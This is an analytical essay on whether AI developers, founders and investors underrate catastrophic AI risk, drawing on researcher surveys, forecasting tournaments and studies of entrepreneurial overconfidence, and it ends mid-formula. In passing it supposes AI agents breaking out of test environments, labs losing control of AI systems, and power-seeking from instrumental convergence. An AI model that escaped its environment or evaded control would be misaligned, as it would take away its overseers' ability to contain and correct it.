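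Some executives give high odds of an AI catastrophe and continue to build. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these executives don't really believe the odds they state. The hurricane surveys suggest that they could believe them and still put off acting, like the residents who agreed that they should leave but were still at home when the evacuation order came. The executives may delay because slowing down costs money today, while the catastrophe, if it comes, is some years away.

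## Whether AI developers rate the risk too low

Researchers can't check a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk against the true risk, so they have to look for indirect signs of bias. If money or pride lowers estimates, developers should give lower estimates than equally informed people who have less to gain. If developers are too hopeful about AI in general, some of their past forecasts should have proved too optimistic. If every lab thinks it is safer than its rivals, some labs are wrong. But even with clear evidence of bias, we wouldn't know how large the danger is.

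### What AI researchers say about extinction

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 of them in autumn 2023. One version of the main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

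The latest results, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

| | Autumn 2023 | December 2024 |
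|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the sample | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar, median | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled but the mean hardly moved, so researchers had probably become only a little more worried. Because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10, a small change of opinion can shift the median from 5 to 10. One of the three versions of the question had already produced a median of 10 percent in 2023.

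Researchers also disagree widely. In the later survey, a quarter of them answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. The writer Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. A large share of the field is far too frightened if the true chance is near 1 percent, or far too calm if it is near 25 percent.

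### Who answered, and what they meant

With a response rate of 10 percent, answers from the people who didn't respond could greatly change the result. If all of them thought the risk was below 1 percent, the true median would be below 1 percent too.

Grace defends the 2023 survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, so few could have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The best evidence comes from people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI risk, yet their median estimate was also 5 percent.

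This is a good answer to the objection that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey. It is less reassuring about the estimates themselves, because people who had barely considered the question were presumably guessing, and may have repeated a figure they had heard. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the same question to 241 AI language models. The models' median was 10 percent, and 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Language models learn from what people write, which is probably why their median agrees with the human one.

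Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics also object to the question itself, because they think asking about extinction in this way encourages people to take the idea seriously. A researcher who means "very unlikely" may also write 5 percent, as members of the public seem to do when they can write any percentage. But that can't explain answers like 25 percent, which nobody would write to mean "very unlikely".

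Wording affects other answers in these surveys. In 2023 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Since the researchers' answers to nearly the same question differed by 69 years, they probably don't hold a precise opinion about extinction either.

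### Knowledge, jobs and worry

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning and received 111 responses, a rate of 10 percent. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

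| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry staff were slightly calmer than academics on the first and last statements and slightly more worried on the other two. If working for a company made people complacent, they should have been clearly calmer. AI Impacts similarly found in 2023 that the median risk estimate was at least 5 percent among both industry and university researchers. Neither result is much evidence about frontier labs. Field's industry group was small and included ordinary engineers, and AI Impacts thinks its latest sample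 contains too few people from frontier labs, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

The safety researchers knew the arguments best, but there were only about ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship. Among all the participants, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, although it is one of the main reasons people give for expecting AI systems to seek power. The least worried participants were also the least familiar with such ideas.

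Field thinks many experts are unconcerned partly because they haven't encountered the arguments. That would be ignorance rather than optimism bias, and reading the arguments would correct it. But people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. The 2023 AI Impacts survey also counts against Field's explanation, because respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. The two findings may not conflict directly, since Field measured knowledge of technical terms and agreement with statements, whereas AI Impacts asked how much respondents had thought about the subject and what probabilities they assigned.

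Specialists in AI risk do give alarming answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged that, if current trends continued, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But losses of $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, and such losses fall far short of the end of civilisation. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes that the participants specialised in assessing AI risk. The critics' point that worried people choose this field therefore applies to them.

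This kind of selection can matter a lot. Before a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

Selection also works in the other direction. People who doubt that AI will achieve much are less likely to spend a career on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may therefore include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This makes it hard to find a neutral group that understands AI well.

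### Experts and the public

The public has less at stake in AI companies than AI experts do, and is more pessimistic about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

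This looks like optimism among the experts, but they may know more than the public. They could also be right about the benefits and wrong about the danger, since a technology can benefit a country for nineteen years and ruin it in the twentieth. The public's view isn't a reliable standard for comparison either, because people's answers about extinction depend so much on how the question is asked.

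AI researchers don't seem preoccupied with extinction either. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 of them in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with a median risk estimate of 10 percent, because researchers can think the risk is that high and still worry more about harms they see every day.

Experts disagree largely about questions that evidence could settle. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and much less over values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the much more pessimistic Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they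 disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. The guests' public arguments may differ from what convinced them.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival. About half of the 170 participants were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead (Clancy, 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*).

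1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the groups so that experts and superforecasters could argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Participants saw what other groups had written and gave their final answers.

Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. The two groups still ended far apart on the probability of human extinction from AI this century, with a median of about 3 percent among the AI experts and about 0.4 percent among the superforecasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the experts' median as the tournament's figure.

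Superforecasters are a better comparison group for developers than most because they have no careers in AI to protect. If developers share the views of the tournament's AI experts, they are more pessimistic than the superforecasters. But the superforecasters' good record of predicting elections and oil prices may not carry over to an unprecedented technology.

When the institute later checked the forecasts that had come due, the superforecasters had been less accurate than the experts on AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 percent. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several tests of AI systems, the superforecasters by more. Across all the subjects in the tournament, though, the two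 groups were about equally accurate, and people who feared extinction predicted the near future about as well as people who didn't.

The superforecasters seem to have adjusted their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, reports when people expected AI to complete software tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, with 80 percent success. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. The research organisation METR uses this kind of task length to measure AI systems.

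AI researchers have underrated progress as well. In 2016, researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, that date had moved to 2042. In 2023, they thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. If even a few of them meet that standard, the forecast was about 19 years too late.

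Some researchers may have learned to be cautious about dramatic predictions from the field's history. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe? (2026)* describes how earlier AI researchers made extravagant promises, and how the field lost its reputation in the "AI winters" when those promises failed. Academics then became wary of making such predictions.

The heads of frontier labs have made bolder forecasts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the first results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly. Industry leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median expert expected considerably less progress. Even if the leaders are right about how fast AI improves, they could still misjudge how dangerous it is.

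### Progress and danger

A forecast of catastrophe by a certain date combines two estimates:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, if there is powerful AI)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that powerful AI will exist by 2035 and a 10 percent chance that, if it does, it will cause a catastrophe by then. Her overall estimate of the risk is 2 percent. If progress convinces her that powerful AI is 80 percent likely by 2035, her estimate rises to 8 percent, even though she thinks the technology is no more dangerous than before.

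People who underrate progress will therefore tend to underrate the danger over the next ten years. They needn't underrate the danger over the whole century, because powerful AI would arrive this century whether it came in 2035 or 2060. The earlier date would add to the century's danger mainly if it left people too little time to prepare. Progress could also raise or lower the second estimate, depending on whether the new systems proved hard or easy to control.

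People who expect fast AI progress don't always see more risk in it. Ordinary Americans expect slower progress than experts do, yet about half of them think it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity. A lab director, by contrast, may believe that superintelligence is two years away and will be perfectly safe. We couldn't learn whether she is right about safety by checking her forecasts of progress.

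To test whether AI developers rate the risk too low, researchers would need forecasts about harm. They could ask developers how likely it is that one of their agents will break out of a test environment in the next six months, or that a criminal will use their model in a serious attack, and then count how often these events happen. Researchers could have used the incidents of 2026 to check such forecasts if the labs had published them beforehand.

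### People who fear everything

In the tournament, people who gave high odds of extinction from AI also tended to give high odds of other catastrophes. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about disease as well. Their median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100 was 10.25 percent, compared with 4 percent for the superforecasters. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did.

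This fits the suspicion that people who warn about AI are fearful in general. If someone expects the worst from viruses, bombs and AI alike, her estimate for AI may have little to do with what she knows about it. Clancy, who was studying biological risks, leans towards the superforecasters' figures.

But a shared belief could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks governments respond badly to new dangers has a reason to worry about both pandemics and AI, and may be right about governments. People who work on different threats to human survival also often know each other, and may have learned to think about those threats in the same way. The correlation would count more against the fearful forecasters if they had also predicted too many smaller disasters, but their record on near-term questions was no worse than other people's.

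### Does every lab think it is the safe one?

Labs often start by claiming to be more responsible than their competitors. OpenAI's founders, several of whom had worried about Google, wrote in 2015 that the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Some of OpenAI's senior staff then left to start Anthropic, which argues that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it.

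Only one AI lab can be the safest, but founders who each expected their lab to be safer than an earlier one could all have been right. OpenAI could have been safer than Google, and Anthropic safer than OpenAI. Founders also have to persuade investors and recruits that the world needs another company, so their statements are a poor guide to what they believe.

A survey of staff would be better evidence. Suppose employees at four labs all put the chance that their own lab will cause a catastrophe at 2 percent, and the chance for each of the other three at 5 percent. Staff and outsiders would then disagree about every lab, so at least one set of ratings must be wrong, although the survey couldn't show which. Wishful thinking could explain the gap, but so could the fact that employees know about their own lab's safeguards and may not know about their rivals'. To separate the two explanations,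 researchers could give everyone the same detailed information about all four labs and see whether the gap closed.

Nobody appears to have published such a survey, so the evidence on staff opinion is anecdotal. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and called both companies reckless. In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. He was describing his colleagues' beliefs from memory while explaining why he had left.

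The campaign group Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Palisade found them through its own contacts. It admits that they aren't representative, because people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and safety teams were overrepresented.

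Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. He may be right about his own work, but thousands of people could reason the same way, and it would be surprising if all of them were making AI safer. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

### Optimism about software

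There is firmer evidence that engineers are too optimistic about their own projects. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviews 65 articles on biases among people who write software. It names optimism bias as one reason projects run late and over budget, in software and elsewhere. In one study it covers, people in technical roles, such as developers, gave more optimistic estimates for web-development tasks than people in non-technical roles, such as managers.

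Developers' understanding of the work does not necessarily make their forecasts better than a manager's, because someone who knows how to build a thing can easily picture each step going well. A manager may remember only that the last three projects were late, and so take the outside view without trying to.

People who misjudge how long a website will take to build can still judge the risk of a catastrophe accurately. The review also mentions a habit more relevant to safety, which is that programmers often write tests to confirm that their code works when they should be trying to make it fail. A safety team that tested an AI system this way could approve it in good faith after missing a serious fault.

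AI researchers expected their field to advance more slowly than it did. Technical people may be too optimistic about their own tasks and too cautious in predicting what everyone else will collectively achieve. If so, a developer could expect AI to become dangerous later than it will and underestimate the chance that her own safeguards will fail.

### The odds that developers state

If developers underrate the risk, one might expect them to give low figures. Many of the figures they have given in public are high.

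| Who | When | Stated chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ending humanity |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things going very badly |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction within ten years |
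| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a joint slowdown |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dying because of AI smarter than people |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. Williams's figure is second-hand, from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), while Irving gave his own in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Others describe the risk without giving a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of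 AI very soon. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for the world to treat the danger as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gave no probability.

These statements seem at first to refute the claim that developers are too optimistic. Amodei's range starts at the median estimate of AI researchers in general and goes well above it, even though he has far more to lose than they do if people become frightened of AI. A strong bias should have pulled his estimate below theirs.

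Famous quotations can't show what the typical developer believes, because people who state high odds of catastrophe attract attention and many executives have never given a figure. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks the chance is effectively zero, according to Field.

A high overall estimate of the risk can also hide optimism about one's own lab. A chief executive might put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent if a rival builds superintelligence first, but at 5 percent if his own company does. If he thinks each is equally likely to be first, his overall estimate would be 15 percent, and he would sound like a pessimist. But if the true chance is 25 percent in both cases, he is underestimating the danger of his own project by a factor of five, and he is using that 5 percent estimate to decide whether to build.

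Interviewers could easily ask for the two figures separately. Until they do, the high odds these developers give are good evidence that they have noticed the danger, but we can't infer much from them about whether the developers trust themselves too much.

### Could the stated odds still be too low?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers rate the risk too low, even an executive who puts it at 25 percent. But their case is based on arguments about how AI systems work, which the surveys can't test.

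Some critics think the estimates are meaningless, whether high or low. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning, points out how many steps would have to succeed for an AI system to produce a virus that killed everyone. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason not to treat 10 percent as a measurement. It applies equally to a developer's claim that the risk is negligible, which also has consequences because a company that releases a system is relying on it.

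A few years ago, researchers underestimated how soon AI would gain some capabilities. This gives some reason to think that their estimates of near-term risk were also too low, unless they overrated the danger of those capabilities. The whole field made this mistake, including people with nothing to gain from AI companies, so it looks more like ordinary underestimation of a fast-moving technology than wishful thinking among developers.

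### Do people act on these beliefs?

Finally, people may state these odds without quite believing them. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes AI researchers who say AI will surely soon surpass people at every mental task, but who "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". SmarterArticles says the same about the public. In the YouGov survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and many of the same people presumably expected AI to destroy humanity.

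People who say the risk is high but carry on as before aren't necessarily inconsistent. Someone who gives up her chatbot loses a useful tool without changing the risk of extinction. A junior researcher is in nearly the same position if her employer can replace her in a week. Carrying on is stronger evidence of disbelief when the person could change the outcome, as a chief executive can. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much competition constrains them and could simply stop on their own.

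Some people have resigned, including Coxon and Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. But people who leave no longer have a say in what the labs build.

AI researchers are divided about how fast AI should be developed. In December 2024, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar ruin was 10 percent. At that time, 34 percent thought faster development would be best over the next five years, 29 percent favoured the current speed, and 34 percent wanted it slower, while 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the question and the group surveyed were different.

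A person can put the risk at 10 percent and still want AI to progress faster without contradicting herself, for instance if she expects AI to cure a disease that is killing her child, or thinks that delay would only help a more dangerous developer. AI Impacts could check how seriously researchers take their own risk estimates by comparing them with their answers about how fast AI should progress. If those who say 25 percent are much keener to slow down than those who say 1 percent, the estimates affect their thinking. If both groups want the same speed, they probably gave a number only because the survey asked for one.

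## Whether founders and investors are too optimistic

An investor in an AI company usually has one belief about whether the investment will make money and another about whether the technology will be safe, and either can be wrong while the other is right. An investor who loses everything because customers preferred a cheaper chatbot was too optimistic about money, but nobody else was harmed. Another might correctly expect a system to make a fortune but wrongly expect the company to keep it under control.

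Nearly all the research on founders and investors concerns their beliefs about profit, because researchers can compare expected profits with actual ones. Too much optimism about profit could still make AI more dangerous by bringing more money and companies into the field, whatever founders and investors believe about safety.

### Owners who were certain of success

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm. The typical owner had been in business for a year and worked at least 60 hours a week. Each owner gave the odds, from 0 to 10 out of 10, that their own business would succeed, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

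| Stated odds of success | Their own business | Any business like theirs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 out of 10 | 95% of owners | 78% of owners |
| At least 7 out of 10 | 81% | 39% |
| 10 out of 10 | 33% | 11% |
| Average odds | 8.1 out of 10 | 5.9 out of 10 |

Earlier studies had found that at least half of new businesses closed or changed hands within five years, so the owners were only a little too hopeful about other people's firms but much too hopeful about their own. Owners with good prospects were barely more confident than the rest. Cooper and colleagues found that nine facts about each owner and firm that might predict success, such as education and starting capital, together explained only 1 percent of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves.

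These figures may exaggerate the error. A business that changed owners may have been sold at a good profit, and the survey let owners define success for themselves. Cooper and colleagues also questioned people who had already committed to their businesses, and people tend to exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it. The owners may have become this confident only after they started, in which case their confidence doesn't explain why they started.

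*Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014), a review, describes a British study that avoids this timing problem. Dawson and three colleagues measured how far employees overestimated their future earnings, then followed those who later went into business for themselves. The optimists earned less in business than the pessimists did. But in Swedish surveys, entrepreneurs were more hopeful about the national economy than other people and also forecast it more accurately, so founders can be more optimistic than others because the others are too pessimistic.

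### Betting on one's own skill

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether confidence draws people into crowded markets, using a 1999 experiment with students at two American universities. In each round, the students chose simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50. Every other entrant lost $10, and anyone who stayed out neither gained nor lost. If the market had room for four, nine entrants would break even as a group, and eleven would lose a total of $20.

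The ranking was random in half the rounds and in the other half depended on how well the students did at puzzles or in a quiz on sport and current events. More students entered when the ranking depended on skill, and entry was highest when the invitation had told them that skill would matter. When asked to forecast how many others would enter, the students correctly expected too many entrants in the skill rounds but entered anyway, so they seem to have thought that the others would lose.

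Camerer and Lovallo concluded that people who volunteer for a contest of skill forget that their opponents volunteered too. A gifted researcher who starts an AI lab may be right that she is better than most engineers, but she will compete with other gifted researchers who started labs for the same reason. *What Competition?*, which combined a study of real founders with an experiment, found that people decided whether to enter a market mainly by judging their own competence and paid little attention to their rivals.

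The experiment has not replicated well. Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated it in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that skill-based ranking increased entry. When people knew in advance that skill would matter, fewer of them entered, because the women who signed up entered less often. This was sensible, since they did worse than the men on the sports quiz. In a second experiment, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, skill-based ranking made no difference.

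People may also enter contests because they like competing. In a Chinese study that Åstebro and colleagues review, 700 heads of firms were keener than 200 other people to enter a market where success depended on skill, but on average they did not overrate their performance compared with the other group.

### Inventors who were told to stop

Some Canadian inventors pay a centre that began at the University of Waterloo to assess their ideas. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, found that after the centre advised inventors to stop, 29 percent kept spending money on their projects and 51 percent kept spending time on them. These further efforts produced little or nothing of value.

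Åstebro and his co-authors surveyed 820 inventors and 300 other Canadians. The inventors were more optimistic in general and more overconfident, meaning they overestimated their scores on a general knowledge test. Only optimism predicted who would ignore the advice, and optimists spent 166 percent more than pessimists after hearing it. Money already spent also mattered. An inventor who had put in $10,000 typically put in another $10,000.

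This is better evidence than the survey of business owners, because each inventor had received a specific forecast from someone with no stake in the project. But most inventors stopped spending money, and those who carried on may also have had motives other than hope. The AlphaGalileo press release *Want Entrepreneurs to Work Harder?* describes a study in which entrepreneurs became more committed to their businesses when told they would fail. One of the researchers suggests that people who identify with a business take such a forecast almost as a personal attack.

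### Long shots taken knowingly

A founder may know that she will probably fail and still think the attempt worthwhile. Of the 510,654 American businesses founded in 1996, more than half had failed six years later, but 175 had annual sales above $100 million. Among 22,000 start-ups that raised venture capital between 1987 and 2008, nearly three-quarters left their founders with worthless shares. Founders' stakes were still worth an average of $5.8 million, because a few companies sold for billions. A founder who can afford to lose might accept those odds without misjudging them.

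Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, studied 1,091 inventions and found that only 7 to 9 percent reached the market. Of the 75 that did, most lost money and six earned returns above 1,400 percent. Someone who had invested in all the inventions would have earned 11.4 percent a year, less than venture capital funds usually earn but more than a savings account pays. But individual inventors can't spread their money across a thousand inventions, and most of them lose money.

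If founders knowingly take long shots, they should be fonder of risk than other people, but the evidence that they are is mixed. Norwegians who put more of their wealth into shares were more likely to start companies, but Chinese heads of firms chose between safe and risky bets much as other people did. *Skewness seeking* (Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto, 2015) found in a laboratory experiment that both students and executives took more risks when a gamble offered a small chance of a large prize. Love of risk did not explain this, and neither did overestimating their own skill, because participants knew the exact odds. The results suggest that they gave the good outcomes more weight than the odds justified, which is a kind of optimism that better information about the odds wouldn't correct.

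Founders also get things besides money from a company. By one estimate, the typical American who has been self-employed for ten years has earned 35 percent less than an employee would have. In experiments, people give up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to have the result depend on their own answer to a question rather than a partner's. This desire for control could matter a great deal in AI, because someone who thinks the technology will shape the future may accept a poor expected return in exchange for control over it.

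Åstebro and colleagues conclude that no single explanation accounts for why people start companies. But American founders put their chance of reaching $10 million in sales at more than five times the true rate. This is hard to explain if they are knowingly gambling on a small chance of success, because they would then have no reason to get the odds wrong.

### How a group can gain from overconfident founders

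Overconfident founders can be useful to everyone else. Suppose that people choose in turn between two technologies, and that each has a private hint that is right two times in three. The first two people choose the same technology. The third person's hint favours the other one, but she reasons that their two hints outweigh hers and copies them. So does everyone after her. One time in nine, the first two hints are both wrong and the whole group chooses the worse technology, even though the later members' combined hints would have revealed the mistake.

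An overconfident person acts on her own private information instead of following the crowd, so others can learn what she knows from her choice. In Bernardo and Welch (2001), *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, such people fail more often than those who follow the crowd, but a group that includes some of them makes better decisions. The best proportion of overconfident people depends on the size of the group, the accuracy of private information and the degree of overconfidence. *Overconfident entrepreneurs* offers preliminary evidence that such entrepreneurs add value on balance because they invest more in innovation, although they often borrow from informal lenders at high cost.

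In Bernardo and Welch's model, the entrepreneur bears the losses from her own mistakes, and others learn by watching her. The model fits a start-up that wastes its investors' money on a bad chip design, but it may not fit a company that loses control of a dangerous AI system, because that failure could also kill the people who were supposed to learn from it.

### The most hopeful of ten firms

The firm that builds a dangerous system may underestimate the danger even if the industry as a whole does not. Suppose building a certain system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten firms estimate that chance independently. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 2.3 percent, and the firm that made it is the most likely to build the system.

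The table gives the chance that at least one firm will build if the errors follow a bell curve and each firm builds when its estimate is below 5 percent.

| Number of firms | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 29% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 82% |

If all ten firms knew the true risk, none of them would build. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any member of a group can act alone, someone will act more often than is best for everyone, even if all the members care only about the common good. Once one firm has started, competition may draw in others whose estimates of the risk were higher.

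The same selection could explain some of the optimism among business owners. People who overestimate the demand for a new café are more likely to open one, and Cooper and colleagues surveyed only people who already owned a business.

Firms that read the same research will make some of the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. If half the variance in the estimates came from errors that all ten firms shared, the lowest estimate would average about 4.6 percent. Pooling the estimates would help more, because the average of ten independent estimates has a standard deviation of 1.6 points and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling below 5 percent. Bostrom and colleagues therefore favour a principle of conformity, under which a firm would hesitate to act alone when others with similar information have declined.

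Critics reply that people who act without general consent have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly support their principle. A rule that held back reckless firms would also have held back many inventors and dissidents. The objection is strongest where others can undo a mistake, as they can with most inventions, and weaker where a single failure would be irreversible.

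Researchers could distinguish selection from bias by asking the firm with the lowest estimate to judge some unrelated risks. If its first estimate was low by chance, the later ones should be about right on average. If the firm has an optimism bias, it would keep underestimating them.

### Investors who can lose only their stake

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they paid for their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, other people bear the rest.

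Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into an AI project. It has a 20 percent chance of earning her a profit of $10 billion, and otherwise she loses her stake. The 80 percent chance of failure includes a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion. Her expected profit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or $1.2 billion, while the public's expected loss is $10 billion. She will invest even if she knows the odds exactly, and learning that the risk of disaster was really 3 percent would hardly change her mind if her chance of success stayed at 20 percent.

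Limited liability doesn't protect an investor's life. If a disaster could kill everyone, an investor who understood the risk would have a strong personal reason to hold back. But most shareholders own far too little of a company to influence it. A woman with $500 of AI shares in her pension fund would give up some expected profit by selling them, without reducing the chance of extinction.

Venture capital firms have a further reason to favour risk. They own shares in many companies and earn most of their money from a few, so they may want each founder to attempt something huge. A founder with everything in one company might prefer a smaller and safer success. Pressure from investors could make her take more risk even if neither side has misjudged the risk.

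### What interest rates might reveal

Bond traders may give a better idea of what investors expect, because they have money at stake and no particular attachment to AI. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would rise if markets expected AI either to transform the economy or to kill everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years, and when people save less, borrowers must offer higher interest rates.

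A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + δ + θg

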